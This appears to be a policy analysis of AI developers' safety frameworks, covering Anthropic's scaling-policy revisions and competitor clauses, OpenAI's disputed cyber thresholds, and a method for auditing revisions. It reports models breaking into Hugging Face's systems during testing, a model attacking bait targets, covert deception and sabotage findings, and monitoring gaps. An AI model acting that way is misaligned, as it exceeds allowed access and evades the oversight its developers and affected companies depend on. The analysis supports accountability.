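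Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the idea from the footnote to the introduction. It describes a collective action problem, in which each developer would be better off if all of them were careful but may lose by being careful alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has "not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

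The rewrite also reversed the starting point. As GovAI explains, the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if its competitors did not match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic has to strengthen once there is evidence that other companies have done so or that it has a clear lead.

An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic must delay. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same argument. Anthropic must then match their safeguards or delay.

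Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless or Anthropic cannot find out how careful its rivals are. Those are probably the most likely circumstances, and the ones in which outsiders most want a commitment. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. OpenAI rated a model High for AI self-improvement a week after Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold, which makes it hard to argue that no competitor was close.

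Version 3.4 attaches some procedural conditions to the marginal risk argument, besides the Board and Trust approval it sometimes requires. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from AI is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These conditions make the exception more visible, but they apply only once Anthropic has concluded that the overall risk is high.

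### The clauses at other developers

OpenAI added its own competitor clause to the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The table compares it with Anthropic's second version.

| Condition | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
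| Proof required | None stated | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it |
| Effect on overall risk | Its own contribution would be small | No meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm |
| Lowest level allowed | None stated | More protective than the rival |
| Disclosure | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI | Announce the change and share evidence that its safeguards remain stronger |

OpenAI's conditions are tighter. The company cannot rely on a forecast, and an outsider could compare its safeguards with the rival's if both companies published enough about them. But OpenAI confirms the facts itself, and its safeguards need only be slightly better than the rival's, which is a low standard if the rival is reckless.

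Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is closer to Anthropic's third version. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because, it says, they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. It warns that the company's own adoption may depend on what other developers do, but does not specify how many or which ones, so a reader cannot tell what would commit the company to the recommendations or release it from them.

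Meta needs no separate exception, because a rival's release can mean that its model no longer meets the "uniquely" threshold. The duty then ends without anyone having to invoke a clause, get approval or announce a change, which makes this arrangement the hardest of these for an outsider to notice in use.

### Two developers and one pause

A simple example can test the arguments for and against such clauses. Suppose developers A and B are both close to building a model that can automate AI research. With their current safeguards, the risk of a catastrophe is 4% if A gets there first and 10% if B does, because B is less careful. Either could reduce its figure to 1% by pausing to finish its safeguards. A has a 60% chance of being first if neither pauses or if both do, but only 20% if it pauses alone.

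| Who pauses | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4% |
| Only A | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% |
| Both | 1% |

With these numbers, the argument for competitor clauses is correct. Pausing would make A's own model safer but raise the overall risk, because B would probably get there first. An unconditional duty to pause would require A to do something harmful.

The conclusion depends on how much of its lead A would lose. If A could pause and keep a 50% chance of being first, the overall risk would fall to 5.5%, and A ought to pause. At a 40% chance, the risk is the same whether or not A pauses. The conclusion also depends on A being more careful than B. If A's current safeguards were as weak as B's, the risk with no pause would be 10%, and it would fall to 8.2% even if A paused alone and lost most of its lead.

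At this point, outsiders cannot predict whether A will pause, even if they have read its policy closely and agree with A that its model has crossed the threshold. The answer changes if A's private estimate of its chances after a pause is 45% instead of 35%, and a company that wants to continue can choose the lower figure in good faith. Similarly, GovAI thinks Anthropic's old clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

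B may also believe that it is the careful one. If so, it would do the same calculation with the names reversed and reach the same conclusion. Each developer could cite the other while following its own policy, and the risk would stay at 6.4% by A's estimate, even though together they could reduce it to 1%. Marginal risk arguments tend to miss this difference because each company takes the other's behavior as fixed.

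The details of a clause affect how easily this can happen. Under Anthropic's second version, A could lower its safeguards as soon as it believed that B was about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent ones, and B could then use the same clause because of what A had done. Under OpenAI's condition, the two companies cannot both use the clause at the same time, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other. Under Anthropic's third version, safeguards can rise again, because A must match B once B can show that it has contained the risk. But if both companies had that policy, each might wait for the other to go first.

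### A delay that the threshold did not require

Anthropic slowed down alone in November 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

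The AI research threshold in version 3.4 does not itself require a delay. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause even when no commitment requires it, and the company seems to have done so. This counts in favor of discretion, because the company took a precaution it had not foreseen when it wrote its rules. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and they cannot use the policy to object if Anthropic ends it early.

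The episode also suggests that delaying alone may harm a developer less than the collective-action argument implies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. However, the rise does not show that Anthropic kept its technical lead, and a company may be able to withstand a delay of six weeks but not a year. In the two-developer example, A could stay above the 40% mark after a short pause but would not after a long one.

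In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He argues instead for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, and proposes laws that would limit the pace for everyone. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is broader than any in version 3.4, but he makes it in a parenthetical remark in an essay.

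Amodei also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. If they could publish their findings, they could provide some of the evidence that competitor clauses lack. B would no longer have to rely on A's own account of its safeguards. If B accepted evaluators too, A would find it harder to claim not to know whether B was being careful.

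## Two disputed triggers at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, outsiders twice accused OpenAI of failing to apply its *Preparedness Framework* as written. In February they argued that the company had skipped a safeguard tied to its High threshold for cybersecurity, and in July that its models had already crossed the Critical threshold. In both cases, OpenAI published enough for an outsider to check much of the evidence against the framework's text.

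### The February release

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the preset scores on all three main cyber tests, which no earlier model had done. In the test that simulates attacks on a whole computer network, the model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considers such scores necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so it had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The company applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule that out.

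The dispute was about another safeguard in the same row of the framework. OpenAI promises there to require "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, and cites an appendix with examples of how it could meet that standard. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Developers use their own models heavily, so a misaligned model that is good at hacking could do damage inside the company even if no customer misuses it.

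OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitors reviewed activity only after it had happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment, but argued that the framework did not require more. In a note near the end of the system card, it wrote that the framework's wording "is ambiguous, and could give the impression that safeguards will be required" whatever the model's other abilities. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

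The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitment and thereby violating a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as saying the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side and reports that two other close readers of such documents, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed with Calvin.

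### Two readings of one table

OpenAI's framework lists the threshold, risks and safeguards for High cyber capability in separate columns. In the safeguards column, the only condition for the misalignment safeguards is large-scale internal deployment. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI writes that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitors could, if it also had long-range autonomy, "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction.

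OpenAI has a reasonable case for its reading. The phrase was already in the 2025 text, so the company did not invent it after seeing the test results. The safeguard is presumably meant to address the risk in the neighboring column, and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI tells staff to choose safeguards by working out how harm could plausibly happen in a particular deployment. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, the safeguard is unnecessary.

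But the critics' reading fits the wording better. OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, but not autonomy. The appendix that the clause cites is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has met the misalignment standard, and one is that the model is incapable of acting autonomously. If the standard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, that argument would be useless for any model that had to meet it. The appendix makes more sense if OpenAI has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in order to comply.

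| What tests show about long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | OpenAI must have the safeguards | OpenAI must have the safeguards |
| The model lacks it | OpenAI can comply by documenting the tests | OpenAI need do nothing |
| The tests cannot settle it | OpenAI must have the safeguards | Depends on who has the burden of proof |

The two readings differ a lot when tests for autonomy are inconclusive, as they were for GPT-5.3-Codex. With good tests, the difference would be little more than paperwork.

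### A condition without a test

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on the command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on those proxies, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

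The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges set by Irregular, an outside security firm, which involve planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI thought the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours. OpenAI also said it could not rule out that the model could automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably hardened target. A model able to do that would come very close to meeting the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, although the definition also includes tricking people when an attack calls for it.

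OpenAI therefore applied two burdens of proof in the same document. It treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards, but uncertainty about its autonomy as a reason not to. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as it treated hacking, its own reading of the clause would probably have required the misalignment safeguards. This objection holds even if OpenAI is right about what it meant by the clause.

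OpenAI could reply that if a company assumed its models had every ability it cannot measure, it would end up applying every safeguard to every model. OpenAI also had some evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was not inclined to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but non-zero rates of covert deception. But Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors, and warned that this may weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do. The framework allows OpenAI to rely on a model's good behavior as well as on its inability, but expects the company to make that case in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. On OpenAI's reading, the framework did not require such a report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

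### Who should bear the cost of an ambiguity

When other methods of interpretation fail, courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, because that party could have written it more clearly. Doubts about an unclear criminal statute can instead favor the accused, but the accused did not write the statute. OpenAI wrote the clause that binds it, so even if the clause was ambiguous, neither rule gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

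OpenAI had two manageable alternatives. It could have limited internal use of the model until its monitors could stop harmful actions as they happened. It could also have published an amended clause before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should. OpenAI's leadership can amend the framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, so this would have taken little more than a decision and a new document. Outsiders would then have known what the promise meant before OpenAI relied on it, and could have objected to the amendment as a change to the framework.

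If ambiguity is always read against the author, a company that discloses a problem itself, as OpenAI did, may suffer for it and then keep quiet next time or promise less. A limited version of the rule avoids most of this. The company would follow the stricter reading for the current model but could amend the text for later ones. An exception might be fair if the company had records from when it wrote the clause showing that it meant the looser reading all along. OpenAI's note described its intention but offered no such record.

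OpenAI said that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI did not change the clause. It also did not reissue the framework in May, although it had a natural opportunity when it published its separate compliance document and wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks.

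### The breach and the Critical threshold

In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, but several outside experts thought the breach met the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before continuing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

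A model can reach Critical by either of two routes. One requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and the experts' case is weaker on that route. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favored Critical but accepted that the flaws used in the breach might not have been severe enough. A single breach is also little evidence of exploits in "many" systems.

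The experts had a better case under the other route, which requires a novel attack on a hardened target, carried out from start to finish with only a high-level goal. OpenAI itself lists new zero-days as an example of novelty, and Johnston noted that the model had chained several of them while working independently over a weekend. But readers could disagree about whether Hugging Face was "hardened", and one success does not show how reliably a model could repeat it.

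OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers, overseen by the Board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. In September, OpenAI described Astra, which had no part in the breach, as the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that it had not designated the unreleased model Critical, but the announcement gives no reasons for the difference. OpenAI argued that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. This is relevant to the risk to the public but not to the threshold, because the framework measures what a model can do when it rarely refuses.

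The breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that a model which hacks another company over several days clearly has long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's own reading now required misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI might answer that a test run is not a "large-scale internal deployment", so the clause did not apply. Even so, the incident illustrates a weakness in making a safeguard depend on an ability that nobody can measure well, because a company that underestimates the ability will also leave out the safeguard.

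### What OpenAI halted

At Critical, the framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The table shows what the company did in the weeks after the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach in July | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, until it had safer arrangements; paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | The breach |
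| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra; paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra's test results |
| August 18 | Announced a rewrite of the framework; kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | The breach and Astra's results |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release; kept some smaller experimental runs on hold | Further tests of Astra and its safeguards |
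| September 3 | Released Astra, with the most advanced cyber capabilities restricted | The safeguards were sufficient |

OpenAI never announced a complete halt to Astra's development. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of other workloads remained paused. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

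Whether this satisfied the framework depends partly on when the duty to halt began. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI called its assessment preliminary and had not classified Astra as Critical. In February, the company had treated a model as High simply because it could not rule out High. Had it applied the same approach to Astra, the duty to halt would have begun on August 7. Because it waited for a formal determination, the duty began on September 1, the day OpenAI announced that the safeguards were already good enough.

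OpenAI has a decent answer to this. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI applied some immediately. A literal halt might have been counterproductive, since testing Astra and training it to respect restrictions involve working on the model. If the controls announced on August 7 were the Critical standard, stopping only the work that fell short of them was a sensible way to follow the rule.

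It is hard to tell whether they were. The framework's appendix specifies security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. On August 7, OpenAI said it was still implementing controls for "higher-capability models", such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for model weights. On August 18 it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. On September 1 it gave its clearest public account of what safeguards at Critical must achieve. They must robustly prevent malicious people from using the model for serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorization.

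The large training run had restarted four days earlier. OpenAI says it restarted the run only after putting new requirements in place, so it may well have specified an adequate standard internally first. But some Astra work had continued throughout August, and OpenAI did not publish a document identifying the Critical standard or the date it was complete. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI slowed down and added safeguards, but not that it specified them in the order the framework requires.

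### The case that the threshold worked

The threshold had some effect despite these gaps. OpenAI attributes some measures specifically to the finding that Astra might be Critical. It had already begun to require monitoring when its most capable models used tools in reinforcement learning and evaluations. After August 7, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all Astra workloads. These measures are easier to attribute to the framework than the two-week training pause is, because OpenAI tied the pause to the breach.

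OpenAI reached its unfavorable preliminary conclusion on the evening of August 6 and published it the next day, when no outsider could have known Astra's test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically over its cyber capabilities.

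OpenAI also compared favorably with Anthropic that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote that his company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety.

Astra's release was more cautious than an ordinary launch, and more cautious than a company that cared only about sales would have chosen. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's advanced cyber capabilities and warned customers that its safeguards might wrongly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

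Some evidence also suggested that Astra would be less likely to repeat the July incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the breach and added bait targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the bait targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The delay may have contributed little to this result, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running research projects. But a threshold is useful if it leads a company to check for this kind of behavior before release.

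### The eight questions

| Question | Misalignment safeguards, February | Critical cyber threshold, July to September |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published? | Yes | The threshold is, but not a standard for Critical safeguards |
| 2. Would informed readers agree? | No, though most of the named outside readers rejected OpenAI's reading | Not about the July breach |
| 3. Consequence specified and achievable? | Mostly; OpenAI lists ways to comply | The halt is clear, but not what ends it |
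| 4. Stable and prospective? | The text was stable, but OpenAI explained it only on release | The text was stable while OpenAI planned a rewrite |
| 5. Applied as written? | Probably not | Partly; outsiders cannot check the order of events |
| 6. Reasons given, like cases treated alike? | Reasons given, but doubt counted differently for hacking and autonomy | Good reasons for Astra, none for the model in the breach |
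| 7. Independent decider? | No | No |
| 8. Evidence, hearing and remedy for outsiders? | Useful evidence, but no hearing before release | Useful evidence on Astra, but no hearing before release |

OpenAI does better on giving reasons than the table might suggest. The February dispute might never have started if its system card had been less candid, because the critics built their case almost entirely from documents that OpenAI had published, including its admission that its monitoring was not good enough for a safeguards report.

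Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to settle a dispute over what a clause means before a model ships. This matters most where the text can be read two ways. In February, OpenAI's spokesperson cited the Safety Advisory Group in support of the finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The group may have been right, but it is an internal committee and could not give critics an independent ruling on the clause.

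### The missing rewrite

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that it did not yet possess a Critical model and expected to update the framework before it did. It announced the rewrite only after finding that Astra might be Critical, and it still linked to the 2025 version when it designated Astra Critical on September 1. OpenAI therefore first applied its highest threshold using a text it had already said it would replace. It had not promised to finish the update in time, however, and AI may simply have progressed faster than OpenAI could revise the framework.

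OpenAI does not seem to have published the replacement by mid-November. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In early November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. On November 17, OpenAI again used the old High and Critical levels in a system card. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, described safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

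OpenAI's practices had therefore moved well ahead of its written rules. Some of the new practices are stricter than anything in the 2025 text, and waiting to see which ones work before writing them down is defensible. But OpenAI did not need to wait before clarifying the February clause, because it already knew what it wanted the clause to mean. Nine months later, readers still had to combine a table from 2025 with a note in a superseded model's system card to learn when a High cyber rating requires misalignment safeguards.

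## Tracing how the thresholds have been changed

OpenAI could have avoided much of the February dispute by amending one clause before it released the model. Outsiders would then have had two versions to compare and a date for the change. Answering the fourth of the eight questions, whether a rule is stable and prospective, requires this kind of comparison, because readers can't tell from a single version of a framework how stable its rules have been.

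### How to audit a revision

An auditor should start from the full texts of the old and new versions, because a company's summary of its own changes may leave something out. Some companies publish a redline, a copy of the new version that marks every insertion and deletion. If there isn't one, the auditor can produce it with ordinary document-comparison software. The auditor then classifies each change separately, since one revision can make a policy stricter in one place and looser in another.

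| Class | How to recognize it | Example from Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | The same cases call for action, but readers disagree less about which they are | Version 3.1 spelled out that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it |
| Tightening | The company must act in some cases where it previously had a choice | Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an external review |
| Loosening | The company has a choice in some cases where it previously had to act | Version 2.2 exempted more insiders from a security standard |
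| Moving | A duty leaves the policy and reappears in another document or section | Version 3.0 turned some security requirements into advice for the whole industry |

The simplest way to test a change to a threshold is to look for a model that would cross it under one text but not the other. Version 3.3 redrafted Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making it easier to cross in some cases and harder in others. A model that could replace a leading specialist on a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 crosses only under the new text, because the old one required damage "far beyond" that. A model that cannot replace the specialist but significantly helps a team build something far worse crosses only under the old text.

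When a company moves a duty, the auditor also has to check how binding it is in its new place. A promise that changes from "we will" to "we aim to" is less binding, even if the company now describes it in more detail.

The last step is to compare the date of each change with the dates of model releases, test results and missed deadlines. A revision shortly before a release looks suspicious, but some will fall there by chance. If a company releases a model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has about a 23% chance (14 in 60) of falling in the two weeks before a release. The auditor therefore needs to check whether the change affected what the company had to do about that model.

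### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic is the easiest company to audit because it keeps old versions of its policy online and includes a log of changes at the end of the policy. The table combines that log with the list of versions on Anthropic's policy page.

| Version | Effective | Days since the last | Main changes | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | | | |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Added a threshold for AI research; lengthened the interval between evaluations | No |
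| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | Added a threshold for state weapons programs; split the AI research threshold in two | No |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Exempted more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Yes |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Rewrote the whole policy | No |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Redefined the AI research threshold | Yes |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Gave the Trust powers over external review | Yes |
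| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Yes |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; changed who sees full Risk Reports | Yes |

Half of the eight revisions came in the 134 days after version 3.0. The pace then slowed, and on December 2 Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which had been current for 147 days. Five of the eight revisions changed the AI research threshold, so anyone trying to predict when Anthropic would find that a model had crossed it had to keep starting over.

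Redlines are missing for the revisions where they would have helped most, such as version 2.1. That was a modest revision, whereas a redline of a complete rewrite like version 3.0 might be close to unreadable. On the policy page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates", including a new promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic disclosed only in the log inside the policy that it had also "decided not to maintain" an older promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels.

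Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards, came out 52 days later. Under the older promise, Anthropic would have had to define its ASL-4 evaluations by about then. Version 2.1 contained thresholds for models beyond ASL-3, so the company had done part of the work. But someone who read only the policy page would have seen the new promise but not the one it replaced.

Version 2.0 had also loosened some commitments and added others. The original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy from a model's answers. But it began to require written reports on capabilities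 and safeguards, with comments from internal critics and outside experts.

### Four lapses and the rules that followed

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also reported four instances in which it had fallen short of the first version.

| What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
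| It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without first amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it had to |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required sixfold safety margin | Dropped the fixed margin |

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. A skeptic could object that a company that relaxes each rule it breaks can come into full compliance without changing its conduct. A fair test of such a change is whether the company's reason for it would be good even if the company had never broken the rule.

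The longer interval passes this test reasonably well. The evaluations were three days late on a three-month deadline, an overrun of about 3%, and a short grace period would have dealt with that. Anthropic had a separate reason for doubling the interval. The quarterly deadline made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, and the evaluations were late because staff were improving them. The drawback of a longer interval is that a model can improve for longer between full assessments. Anthropic limited this by also requiring an assessment whenever effective compute grew fourfold.

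Anthropic handled a later, more serious lapse differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing on platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Anthropic's February Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and the policy's log shows no rule being relaxed to fit the lapse. The company also disclosed that, for several weeks, a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to use models, including the advanced Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. It learned of this from an outside tip.

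Because of corrections like this, an auditor has to track a company's findings as well as its rules. METR handled this well when it reviewed the February report's section on AI research. It published one review of the report as first received and another that took Anthropic's planned corrections into account, and it recommends the original to readers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still makes the main criticism, that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

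### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 changed a footnote about insiders, meaning people within the company who might steal a model. The ASL-3 security standard had already exempted Anthropic from stopping "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new footnote extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider and any state-compromised one. The change took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4.

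Anthropic argued that protecting against theft by employees would not much reduce the risk behind its threshold for known weapons. That risk involves large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats a model's restrictions on almost any topic) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model in any case. At the lower of Anthropic's two AI research thresholds, the danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

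This reasoning would have been equally valid a year earlier, but the company published it only when the standard was about to apply. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, provides some evidence of the pressure at the time. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people understood the ASL-3 standard to require that even skilled employees with authorized access could not steal the model, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Before May 14, the text fit the stricter reading better.

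Of all Anthropic's revisions, this one comes closest to adjusting a standard so that a particular model could meet it. Anthropic's position would have been easier to defend if it had published the change months earlier, or had applied the old footnote to Opus 4 and admitted that it fell short. Anthropic did publish a redline and explain the change, which probably did little harm if the company was right about how the threat would arise.

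### Thresholds redrafted close to use

Anthropic redefined two thresholds in mid-2026, each shortly before having to apply it in a difficult case. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on May 26. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were below it, but much less clearly than earlier models. The company was probably already testing both models when it changed the definition. The only reason it gives in its log is that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern".

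Version 3.4 followed a similar pattern for AI research. Since July 8, a model does not cross the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown that would have happened without AI. This loosened the threshold, since some models that would have crossed it under version 3.1 no longer do, and it came a month before the close call in the August *Risk Report*. Anthropic gave a fuller reason for this change. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI progress feeds on itself, and a merely steady overall pace does not suggest that this has begun.

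Anthropic could have removed the suspicion most simply by judging the models under both the old and revised texts and publishing both results. If the results agreed, readers would have no reason to question the timing. The August *Risk Report* does list both revised thresholds in a section on policy changes since the previous report, so readers can at least see that the standard had changed.

Anthropic's later conduct also counts against the view that it changed its AI research threshold opportunistically. Four months after the change, it told investors that it had met the threshold. A company that had rewritten the threshold to avoid crossing it would be unlikely to do that, even if crossing it by then required little of the company.

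Anthropic also made some smaller changes in version 3.4. It used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now has to share them with at least 200 employees, so fewer people can notice a misleading redaction. Anthropic justifies this change by the sensitivity of the information in a growing company. A report may also describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, which means it can omit recent developments. Anthropic's reason is that a long report is difficult to update at short notice. The policy became stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now has to disclose redactions.

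### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. This wording was in version 2.2, and Anthropic removed it in version 3.0. GovAI interprets the old sentence as implying that Anthropic would pause whenever it believed the risk was too high. The table classifies the main changes.

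| Change in version 3.0 | Class |
|---|---|
| Removed the commitment to pause | Loosening |
| Merged the two AI research thresholds into one, at the higher level | Loosening |
| Stopped promising a written case on misalignment at the lower AI research threshold | Loosening, partly moved to industry-wide recommendations |
| Made protection against theft by states a recommendation for the industry | Moving and loosening |
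| Removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and references to cyber operations | Loosening |
| Added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems | Tightening |
| Required Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models | Tightening |
| Required a public Roadmap of safety goals | Tightening, but the goals themselves are not binding |

The new policy kept only the higher of the two old thresholds for AI research, a dramatic acceleration in the pace of progress. As a result, a model that could replace junior researchers without doubling that pace no longer crossed any AI research threshold.

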